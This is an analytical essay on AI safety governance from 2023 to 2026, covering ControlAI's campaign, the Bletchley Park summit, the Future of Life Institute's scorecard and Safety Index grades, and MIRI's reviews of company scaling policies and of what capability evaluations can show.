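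The British government had its own proposal to promote, and it published a survey from the same period. Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults between 9 and 13 October and found that 62% backed a government-supported institute to test powerful AI. The government announced the result one day after the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised to create one. ControlAI and the government had each found a majority for their own plan. The two results are compatible, since a person can want both a treaty and a testing institute, and neither survey asked people to choose between them.

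ControlAI's poll shows that ministers would not have faced a hostile public if they had proposed strict rules. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) again put support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI at 60%. It is less clear how much people cared. When the Campaign for AI Safety reported the poll to its supporters, it also asked them to sign a British petition for a worldwide moratorium on AI development, which had 48 signatures at the time.

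### The communiqué

ControlAI says the campaign made AI a front-page topic among British journalists, and credits it with Sunak's speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. It also says the campaign "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies and ensured that the summit's communiqué did not endorse them. As evidence of the reversal, it says Sunak refused to use the term when expressly asked about it.

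The claim accurately describes the communiqué's text. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as the UK government published it, does not mention scaling or scaling policies. The nearest passage encourages developers to be open and accountable about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A company could satisfy that with a scaling policy or with a much vaguer document.

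It is doubtful that ControlAI "ensured" this. The signatories, who included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the European Union, agreed on a text with hardly any specific mechanisms. Along with scaling policies, they left out licensing, limits on computing power and any kind of pause, and they wrote that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances. They would probably have omitted a months-old idea from one American company even without a campaign against it.

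Kanjun Qiu, who ran the AI company Imbue and attended the summit, wrote afterwards that participants had disagreed about when to restrict the scaling of models, and that some had argued for continuing to scale because their opponents would not stop. This disagreement gave governments a reason to avoid the subject when drafting a statement for everyone to sign.

Mowshowitz recorded that ControlAI was unimpressed by the Declaration at the time, because it referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction, ControlAI's main concern. ControlAI later counted a different omission from the Declaration as a victory.

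### Support for scaling policies outside the Declaration

The claim of a reversed endorsement is weaker, because the British government promoted responsible scaling before and during the summit. Its 27 October paper listed practices close to Anthropic's, including "buffer" thresholds set below the dangerous ones to keep a developer from overshooting them.

The government added some outside scrutiny, which partly met the objection that companies would be judging themselves. It suggested independent audits and thresholds precise enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed them. A developer would tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. (Nate Soares of MIRI thought the government's requests better than nothing and clearly insufficient.)

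Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, then chaired a roundtable at the summit on what developers should do "to scale capability responsibly". In her summary, one of eight by roundtable chairs in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she reported that companies were making significant progress on their safety policies, including those on scaling, and that the policies needed to develop further within months. She also called them "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation.

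The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is even more favourable. It reports that participants welcomed the 27 October paper and pushed all frontier developers to keep developing and publishing such policies. Mowshowitz, who did not share ControlAI's hostility to RSPs, considered this push the summit's main area of substance and called it "an excellent development".

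ControlAI could answer that none of this was a formal endorsement, since the paper was not binding and the government published both summaries as chair of the summit. But if only a formal endorsement counts, there may never have been one to reverse. To show a reversal, ControlAI would need evidence that ministers had planned something stronger and dropped it, such as an earlier draft of the Declaration or an official's account of the negotiations, and its campaign page includes neither.

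Some of the discussion at the summit did favour ControlAI's position. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on losing control of AI and reported that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported her roundtable's view that the burden of proof on safety should stay with the companies selling AI. Several participants wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal footing. One proposal would have presumed some models dangerous until proven safe, but it applied to their release and would not have stopped companies from training them.

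These ideas had better-placed advocates than a month-old campaign group. Shortly before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, had joined prominent Chinese scientists in a statement asking developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. The government also chose Bengio to lead the international scientific report that the summit commissioned. ControlAI may have added to the pressure, but the summit records do not mention the group, and officials could have heard the same argument from people they already consulted.

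### Sunak's speeches and press conference

ControlAI does not quote the question that Sunak supposedly sidestepped, or his reply. His prepared remarks at the close of the summit are at least consistent with the story. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) does not mention scaling, and much of it is about an agreement under which governments would help test new models before their release.

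If the exchange took place as ControlAI describes it, it is weak evidence of a change in policy, because Sunak's government did not withdraw the paper it had published six days earlier. He may have been avoiding a phrase that had become controversial, which would be a small success for the campaign, or he may equally have not wanted to discuss the details of one company's policy at a press conference.

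Sunak disagreed with ControlAI on the larger question of voluntary rules. DatacenterDynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* quotes him defending the voluntary approach to reporters: "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster." LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reports that he conceded "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later. This was a shift from his earlier reluctance to "rush to regulate", but he set no date.

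The speech on extinction is presumably the one Sunak gave at the Royal Society on 26 October, the day after ControlAI released its poll. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology but warned of catastrophic misuse and of humanity losing control of AI. He also told people not to lose sleep over the existential risk. When a reporter at the summit asked when people should start losing sleep, he replied that experts disagreed about the danger but that governments should act despite the uncertainty. The phrase "major extinction risk" somewhat overstates that position. In his closing speech he spoke of "losing control of AI completely" without mentioning extinction, and ControlAI complained about the omission.

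Sunak's interest in the subject also predates the campaign. Ian Hogarth began building a government taskforce to study the risks of frontier AI in June. On 4 September, before ControlAI existed, the government published the summit's objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks and of the need for action.

The press claim is the hardest to assess because British journalists would have written about AI that week in any case. Leahy's interview reached a national newspaper, and the i newspaper covered the poll. But the summit brought Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, and a Chinese vice-minister to Bletchley Park, and ended with Sunak interviewing Elon Musk for 40 minutes. In December, ControlAI turned to a campaign against deepfakes, the target of the most popular proposal in its poll.

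## The Future of Life Institute's rival standard and company grades

While ControlAI campaigned against scaling policies, the Future of Life Institute rewrote Anthropic's policy as a draft for binding law. The institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) came out on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. It compares 17 proposals for governing AI and then sets out the institute's own four-level standard. A year later, the institute began publishing expert grades of AI companies that covered their scaling policies, among other subjects.

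The Future of Life Institute accepted testing models for dangerous abilities but disagreed with Anthropic about who should decide what happens after a test. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated nine days before Anthropic's policy took effect, called for compulsory independent third-party audits and for licences for large training runs. The institute also recommended auditing experts to the British government, including Paul Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes of ARC Evals.

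### The scorecard

The institute marked each proposal on 12 yes-or-no questions. Six concern regulation: registration of AI systems, outside audits, proof of safety from the developer, numerical limits on risk, liability, and limits on computing power. Three cover whether the proposal applies to open-source models, language models and military AI. The other three are whether it contains any safety measures, calls for an international regulator, and refrains from advocating the replacement of humanity by autonomous AI.

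Anthropic's policy earned five ticks, the same five as the British government's paper on emerging processes. Four of them were for things Anthropic had refrained from doing, such as exempting military AI or calling for humanity's replacement. (The computer scientist Richard Sutton's talk on "AI Succession" failed the last question, along with the other eleven.)

Anthropic could hardly have scored much better, because the institute placed the regulatory questions under the heading "Binding regulation proposed", and a company cannot meet that requirement in a document about its own conduct. For example, Anthropic received a cross for numerical limits even though its policy contained numbers, because none of them was a maximum probability of catastrophe and none had legal force.

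Only Yudkowsky's article in TIME got all 12 ticks. The article called for shutting down all large training runs, but it is hard to find liability rules or numerical risk limits in it, so the ticks seem to measure how strict a proposal was rather than how detailed it was. PauseAI's policy got 11, as did the institute's own, which isn't surprising because the institute had chosen the questions and wrote its policy with the answers in mind.

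### Four levels with a regulator behind them

The Safety Standards Policy keeps Anthropic's four AI Safety Levels and describes the first three almost exactly as Anthropic does. The institute added the computing power used in training as a second trigger for the higher levels, and either trigger is enough on its own.

| Level | Computing power | Abilities | Required before training | Required before release |
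| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | No trigger | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, e.g. a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | No trigger | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but unreliable or no better than a search engine | Registration with the national authority | Safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 FLOP | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, shows low-level autonomy, or counts as a "very capable foundation model" under the EU's AI Act | The national authority's approval of a safety plan | Approval, in every country of use, of a calculation that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level |
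| ASL-4 | 10^27 FLOP | Could lead to AGI, alone or combined with other available techniques | An international agency's approval of a safety plan | The agency's certificate that the developer has formally proved the model safe |

The computing trigger partly addresses ControlAI's objection that nobody could test models reliably. A developer with a large enough training run would reach ASL-3 even if its tests found no dangerous capabilities. The international agency could lower the triggers as better training methods produced more capable models with the same computing power.

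The institute based its approval process on that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a drug company to show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. AI developers would have to convince government-appointed experts that a model was safe. If they failed, the model would stay off the market, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous. At ASL-2, auditors would check the developer's cybersecurity and test the model both as a user would and with access to its internal workings.

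For ASL-3, the institute wanted the kind of risk calculation that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear plants, but it did not say how much risk a regulator should permit. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attempt to get catastrophic help from a model succeeds, testers who made 1,000 failed attempts could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. They would need about 30,000 failed attempts to show that the model met the limit, and a real attacker might still use a method that none of them had tried. The institute wanted the calculation to allow for deliberate attacks but did not explain how.

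ASL-4 is much stricter, requiring the developer to give a formal mathematical proof that the model is secure, controllable, resistant to misuse and aligned with human values. Nobody in 2023 could specify "aligned with human values" mathematically, let alone prove that a neural network met the specification, so the requirement amounted to a ban on releasing such a model. Until the international agency existed, an ASL-4 system would also need approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto.

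Two further rules apply outside the approval process. From ASL-2 upwards, a developer would be liable for any harm its models contributed to, including harm done with leaked or stolen weights. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from theft, and the institute's rule would have made it liable for resulting harm if that protection failed. Systems at ASL-4 would also need a kill switch that nobody could remove, so that the authorities could shut down the model and every copy of it. This would be difficult to guarantee for stolen weights, because a thief can alter them.

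### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer's newest model is at ASL-2 and was trained using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer now plans to train a model with the same methods but ten times as much computation, 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the developer can start training without asking anyone. It must test the model by the time training reaches 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a fourfold increase. If the model fails most of the autonomy tasks and gives no more help with biological weapons than a search engine, it is still an ASL-2 model, and the developer can finish training and release it with ordinary safeguards.

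Under the institute's policy, the model is at ASL-3 before anybody has tested it, because the planned training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The developer needs its national regulator to approve a safety plan before it trains the model. It then submits its risk calculation in every country where it wants customers. The clean test results would help its case but would not guarantee approval. No such regulators existed in October 2023, and the institute wanted an immediate pause on systems that did not meet its standards, so the developer could not have begun training.

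If the test at 8 × 10^25 FLOP finds that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic's ASL-3 rules on training and release apply, so both policies put the model at the same level. But Anthropic's policy lets the company decide whether its safeguards are good enough, while the institute's gives that decision to a government.

Anthropic's policy is more detailed about what to do when a model proves more capable than expected during training. A planned run of only 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not meet the computing trigger, so a developer might register the model as ASL-2 and discover halfway through training that it has ASL-3 abilities. Anthropic had written instructions for this case, including locking up the weights. The institute required approval before anyone trained an ASL-3 model, but it did not say what a developer should do if it found that it was already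 training one. It admitted that its framework would need "more specification".

### An immediate pause, and "So let's not pause AI"

The institute called for an immediate pause on all AI systems that did not meet its standards. Yet near the end of the same document, it wrote "So let's not pause AI" and proposed that developers stop training ever-larger models until those models meet reasonable standards.

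The institute explains the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of AI development. "Commercial AI" covers uses that already have commercial value, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and language models that make office workers more productive. "AGI pursuit" means trying to build systems that could make humans economically obsolete. The institute wanted to stop the second and keep the first, as it had in March, so to this extent the contradiction is only in the wording.

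But the levels do not match the two categories. The institute said ASL-4 covers AGI pursuit, while its pause covers every system that falls short at any level. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, where the institute required an audit by a national authority. There was no authority to carry one out, so Claude 2 could not have passed. Read literally, the pause would have taken Claude 2 and every comparable language model off the market, although the institute counted such models among the benefits people could keep.

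The closing line suggests a narrower pause, only on training larger models. This fits the March letter better and is probably what the institute meant. But the line makes the policy sound milder than it was. The March letter called for a six-month pause, while the new one would last until governments had built a system of regulators. For AGI, it would last until someone produced a proof that nobody knew how to begin.

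### Whether the institute conceded the framework

By using Anthropic's levels, the institute gave them some authority. It called the two policies "directly comparable" and described its own as a more detailed variant. An official could have concluded that Anthropic's policy was basically sound and only needed a law to enforce it. Karnofsky hoped governments would build on company policies in this way, while Wasil feared they would.

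The institute was also more permissive about training than its allies. Once the regulators it proposed were in place, a developer could register a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 times ControlAI's proposed cap, and begin without approval unless it expected the model to have ASL-3 abilities.

On the other hand, the shared levels made it harder to defend Anthropic's policy as sufficient. Anthropic itself had written that an ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, so officials could not dismiss the descriptions of danger as campaigners' inventions. If Anthropic was right, it was reasonable to ask why no outsider had to approve such a model before release, when outsiders approve drugs and aircraft. Anthropic's defenders had a partial answer, because ARC Evals had already said that it did not intend scaling policies to replace regulation.

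On balance, the institute gave up little that it needed. It accepted Anthropic's way of describing danger but rejected Anthropic's rule for what a company may do about it, which was what the pause groups objected to. One drawback was confusion over ASL-4, which came to have two meanings. The institute defined it by the potential to lead to AGI, while Anthropic later set lower thresholds for it, such as more advanced help with weapons.

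### The AI Safety Index of December 2024

The institute's next project examined companies' conduct rather than proposed laws. For its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published on 11 December, Tegmark invited seven experts to grade six companies. The experts were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Jessica Newman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Sneha Revanur. Most were academics. Revanur had founded Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

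The institute's staff collected evidence on 42 indicators, from jailbreaking tests to lobbying records, and sorted it into six subjects. They also sent the companies an 85-question survey. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers, and OpenAI declined to take part. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each subject and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each subject, and then averaged the six results.

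Anthropic came first with a C and Meta last with an F. One of the six graded categories was "safety frameworks", meaning scaling policies under any name. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one. Anthropic received a D+ in this category, and the other two each received a D−. The reviewers considered the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy the most comprehensive, but found that none of the three companies had properly defined the conditions for a pause. Wasil had made the same complaint the year before.

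The grading scale partly explains the low grades. To earn a C, a framework had to "probably protect society" and have an external mechanism that encouraged compliance. A B required robust external oversight. A company that wrote a careful policy but enforced it alone would therefore get no more than a D or so. These criteria reflected the institute's main objection of 2023, that voluntary rules are not enough.

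A scaling policy made only a modest difference to a company's overall score. Anthropic scored 1.67 for its framework, and the three companies without one scored 0.35 each. If Anthropic had also scored 0.35, its overall score would have dropped from 2.13 to about 1.91, or from a C to a C−. This estimate ignores the credit that reviewers gave the policy under other subjects, such as governance. Anthropic's framework score was still one of its lower ones and reduced its average.

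The three scores of 0.35 also show how much the reviewers relied on their own judgement. The scale assigned a D to companies with a framework "still in development" and an F to those with a useless framework or no plan to write one. All six companies had promised to write frameworks, and xAI had told the institute that it was working on one, but the reviewers mostly gave the three companies Fs. This departed from the scale, though it may have been a sensible response to promises the companies had not yet fulfilled.

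### What the grades can show

The index has had at least four editions. The overall grades below come from the first edition and two later ones, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 2026 edition also gives the December 2025 grades.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
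| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The companies' broad order is fairly stable, with Anthropic first every time, and no company has had a B overall. Small changes in grades mean much less. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in July 2026 was 0.02 short of a C+, so a few slightly higher marks would have erased its apparent decline.

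The grades measure what companies publish more reliably than what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. For example, it cannot assess how well a company protects its model weights, although that protection was central to Anthropic's original policy.

The reviewers are independent of the companies, but some had already taken positions in the debate. Bengio and Russell both signed the institute's pause letter in 2023, and the institute opened its pre-summit requests with a quotation from Russell. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* similarly notes that several members of the 2026 panel share the institute's fears about advanced AI. A panel with different views might have given higher marks throughout. The ranking is harder to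 attribute to bias, since the reviewers put Anthropic first even though its policy was the pause groups' main target.

Mistral, which came last in 2026, objected to the criteria. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This objection may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but it doesn't explain why the company hasn't published a safety framework.

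### The July 2026 edition

Seven reviewers, four of them from the original panel, graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. The main finding about scaling policies was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers described a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined every company's framework.

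The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which gave up the unilateral pause in version 3 of its policy. The company can now justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those of its competitors. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

OpenAI's retreat was more limited. Since April 2025 it has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to risks created by other developers, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets still list halting development among OpenAI's responses to a "critical" ability.

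Google DeepMind's commitment was weaker to begin with. In 2024 it said that if a model reached a warning threshold too early, it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it did not have to pause. The institute reports a reviewer's judgement that Google DeepMind has since effectively voided even this commitment. It also reports, with little detail, that Meta has backslid.

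Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a D+ in 2024 to a B− in 2026, although the company had dropped the framework's central promise between the two assessments. Anyone who saw only the grades would think Anthropic had made its commitments more binding. The grades are not strictly comparable, because the panel and the indicators had changed. Reviewers also had new work to credit, including detailed threat models and outside review of some risk reports.

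The institute now wants Anthropic to restore its pause commitment. In 2023 it gave the company no credit for that commitment, because none of its scorecard's 12 questions covered it. The two positions are compatible if a voluntary promise has some value but is not enough, though the institute valued the promise more after Anthropic dropped it.

By mid-2026 some companies were again speaking favourably of a pause. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted several companies and countries to stop together under terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause.

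Few of the institute's ideas from 2023 had become standard by then. Reviewers complained that company thresholds were rarely quantitative. The California and New York laws that the institute cites require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, so its law is the closest of the three to the scorecard's demands. But the audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, and developers do not need a regulator's approval before they start training.

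Companies scored worst in 2026 on preparing for AI that humans might be unable to control, where the best grade was a D+. Fortune (2025) had reported only Ds and Fs in the previous edition. Tegmark told the magazine that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

In a summary of the July edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it hopes to create "reputational pressure" that will offset the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Anthropic's "race to the top" relies on much the same mechanism. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited their growing willingness to answer the questionnaire. Two of six companies answered in 2024, five of eight in December 2025, and five of nine in 2026, when xAI no longer took part. Answering shows that a company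 cares about its grade. The grades have had no visible effect on pausing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their policies after the index began.

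## MIRI's review of the companies' safety policies

MIRI graded the companies' policies a year before the Future of Life Institute did, and failed all of them. Its president, Nate Soares, published his review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Soares had only skimmed the companies' answers to the British government, so he added the opinions of Matthew Gray, who had read them more closely. Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine, but that none of the answers came close to being adequate.

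### Conditions for pausing and conditions for scaling

Soares wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk. He also welcomed companies starting to name the conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. The two statements are compatible, because a company that ought to stop today is still better off with a written rule for stopping. But Soares did not discuss ControlAI's worry that governments would treat this first step as sufficient.

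He objected most to the companies' default of continuing to scale. The most conscientious companies planned to do this and gave vague conditions for stopping, which he called "a clear recipe for disaster", though a more dignified one than scaling without admitting the problem. He wanted companies to announce instead that they would not build more capable models or use more computing power unless they really needed to, and to list the signs of such a need.

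The difference is clearest when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were in 2025. Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards and continued. Under Soares's rule, a company with no listed need to go further would have stopped, even if its newest model looked safe. This is stricter than asking developers to prove safety, because under the rule a model's safety would not by itself justify building the next one.

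Soares left the list of needs blank, writing only "[X]", and the rule's effect depends on what goes there. The obvious entry is a rival that is about to build something more dangerous. If that counts, every leading developer could cite the others, and the rule would not restrain any of them.

He was less critical of the rest of the government's list. He thought tests for dangerous abilities were at least harmless, and useful mainly because they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. He approved of reporting to governments and protecting model weights, but wanted it made explicit that humanity could not survive the open release of weights indefinitely. He liked labels on AI-generated material mainly as practice in tracking down who was building AI. He thought the request for research to "identify and address" emerging risks was slightly off because it assumed that companies could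 fix each problem and then proceed, while he expected that the whole current approach to building AI would have to be abandoned.

### Two rankings and a score sheet

Soares and Gray each ranked six companies, leaving out Inflection because it joined the list late. They compared their rankings with a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. For that review, 15 researchers checked each company's answer against the 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave two points for each practice met, one for each possibly met and none for each not met, for a maximum of 84.

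| Company | Soares's rank | Gray's rank | Leverhulme score | Grade on the Leverhulme scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1= | 82% | B |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1= | 74% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 75% | C |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 58% | E |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 48% | F |

Soares said in a footnote that he would give every company an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others". He and the Leverhulme reviewers could both be right about Anthropic, because the reviewers checked whether a company had done what the government suggested, while Soares judged whether its policy was good enough for the danger. He thought all six policies meant imposing huge and unnecessary risks on everyone. A company could have scored all 84 points and still received an F from him, because the government's practices allowed scaling to continue.

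The order at the top and bottom is much the same in all three columns, which is some reassurance that MIRI was not simply rewarding companies that shared its fears. OpenAI is the main exception. It lost most of its Leverhulme points because it had not yet published its scaling policy, which it called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. But its 74% is only about one point behind the 75% of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so one more generous mark would have produced a three-way tie. Outside the score sheet, Gray credited OpenAI for admitting that its existing methods would not work on superhuman systems and for saying what it thought a solution would take. He considered its plan to solve the problem in four years wildly unrealistic, but he wanted other companies to make falsifiable predictions too.

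Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have misunderstood the government's question about how companies check their training data and answered only about its users' data. Meta did badly on protecting weights and preventing misuse, both of which are hard for a company that publishes its weights.

Gray also persuaded Soares to rank Google DeepMind above Microsoft. In a draft, Soares had put Microsoft higher because Google DeepMind's answer seemed to him to dwell on short-term problems such as bias. Gray pointed out that Google DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons, whereas Microsoft never brought up biological risks or catastrophes of any kind. In the published post, Soares still writes that Microsoft comes close to giving lip service to the right priorities and that Google DeepMind offers "low-content corporate platitudes", wording that probably remains from the draft.

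Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the documents alone. For example, one company offered outsiders up to $15,000 for finding security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, but he could not say whether the difference mattered. He thought a proper assessment would have to look at what the companies had done. The Leverhulme reviewers had a similar problem. All six companies met the government's standard for research to advance AI safety, which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded it too loosely.

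### What Soares wanted governments to do first

Soares thought it useful to ask companies for safety policies but much less important than five other steps:

- limits on the computing power used in training, and on models' abilities
- gathering AI chips into known places and monitoring them
- an indefinite halt to the development of better chips
- independent assessments of the risk each company poses
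- a plan for what to do "when we get to the brink"

The first three work together. A limit on computing power depends on a government's ability to see who is using large numbers of chips, and better chips make a training run of any given size cheaper and easier to hide. Soares said little about these three and more about the last two, which he had not seen others discuss.

Soares asked governments to imagine that tests start to show danger, the leading companies announce that they cannot safely proceed, and small research groups are not far behind them. A scaling policy binds only the company that adopted it, so the small groups would carry on. Soares did not expect the problems to be easy to fix, and he wanted a plan in case nobody could fix them until long after the technology was cheap and widespread. The Leverhulme reviewers found that none of the six companies met even the narrower standard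 of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by quickly withdrawing a model. In 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it cited much the same problem Soares had raised, that other developers would keep going.

Soares's list does not include technical alignment research, although MIRI had spent most of its history on it. He doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether such research was making progress. He preferred investment in making humans smarter or in whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in a computer. He considered requiring developers to show that they understand how their models work before scaling, as Miotti and Wasil had suggested for their middle tier. But he thought a regulator would struggle to enforce this, and he would drop the idea if it hindered a complete halt.

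### The actuaries

Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each major company, separately from the benefits it offered. The estimates would help decide whether the company could continue at all. In theory, he wrote, they could also set an "insurance premium" that the company would pay immediately to everyone on Earth in exchange for putting them at risk. The company would pay up front because a payout after human extinction would be useless. He added that somebody ought in some sense to hold a share for future people, who would lose too, because people alive today might otherwise sell off the future too cheaply.

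The panel's estimate would determine whether the premium acted as a ban or a tax. As a rough calculation, suppose the panel puts the chance that a training run kills everyone at 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 800,000 deaths. At $1 million per life, a low figure, the premium would be $800 billion, or $100 per person, which no company could pay. If the panel instead puts the chance at 1 in a million, the premium falls to $8 billion, which a large company might consider worth paying. Nobody in 2023 could have shown which estimate was closer to the truth.

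Actuaries normally work from records of past losses, such as car accidents or house fires. No record exists for AI catastrophes, so a panel would have to rely on judgement, and its answer would depend heavily on who sat on it. Soares wanted actuaries who were "up to the task of appreciating" the existential risk. That is a reasonable requirement, but it comes close to choosing panel members for the conclusion they would reach.

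Soares's doubts about alignment research cause another difficulty. To estimate the risk from a company, the panel would have to judge whether its methods for controlling AI work, and he had just said that he did not trust companies or regulators to judge this. He could reply that a panel should give no credit for methods it cannot assess. Every estimate would then be high, and the panel would in effect be ordering a halt.

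The proposal is stronger as a remedy for self-assessment. Soares wrote that what matters is how companies behave, and that governments needed something better than each company's assurance that it was being careful. Gray, who had found little to compare in the written answers, was very interested. The Future of Life Institute's index later did some of this checking, but its reviewers had no right to inspect companies and no power over what they did next. Soares did not say who would appoint his actuaries or how they would gain access to the companies.

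### MIRI's 2024 strategy

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), published in January, made the priorities in Soares's review official. MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the problem far better and could keep such systems out of reckless hands. If the political will for a halt was lacking, MIRI would settle for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

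Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because it had found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had opened the Senate forum Bourgon attended by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the aim as stopping frontier development "for a very long time".

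According to a footnote to Bourgon's post, one colleague at MIRI disagreed and wanted to keep the focus on research, particularly on safety standards. The colleague expected more from influencing decision-makers inside AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. One reader of the post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

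MIRI's communications strategy, published in May, was blunter. MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It rejected advice to be diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of respectable opinion: "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." It believed that many people at more pragmatic organisations privately agreed with it but said something weaker in public. It left protests to others, although some of its staff took part in them as individuals.

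### What a test can establish

Two papers from late 2024 returned to the tests on which scaling policies depend. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI wrote both, and they treated the subject in much more detail than Soares had. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true before a failed test can count as evidence of safety. For an existing model, they listed three assumptions:

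- The testers have thought of every way in which the model could do harm.
- A model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one.
- The testers have got the best performance out of the model that it can give.

MIRI listed seven assumptions for models that do not exist yet. One is that a weaker, detectable ability must appear before the dangerous one. Another is that the gap between the two is wide enough for a scheduled test to fall within it.

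The size of the gap between warning and danger matters even on Anthropic's original schedule, which tested models at every fourfold increase in effective compute and was meant to leave a sixfold margin. If the true margin is only threefold, a model that just avoids the warning will be dangerous by its next test. Barnett and Thiergart thought that nobody could yet predict the size of the gap, or be sure that there was one.

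Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if a test showed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. They believed that several of the assumptions could not be justified for AI that acts on its own, so the rule as they would apply it would halt the most advanced work, much as Soares's reversed default would.

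The second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), explained that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one. Its best example comes from computer security, where GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw in one set of tests. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

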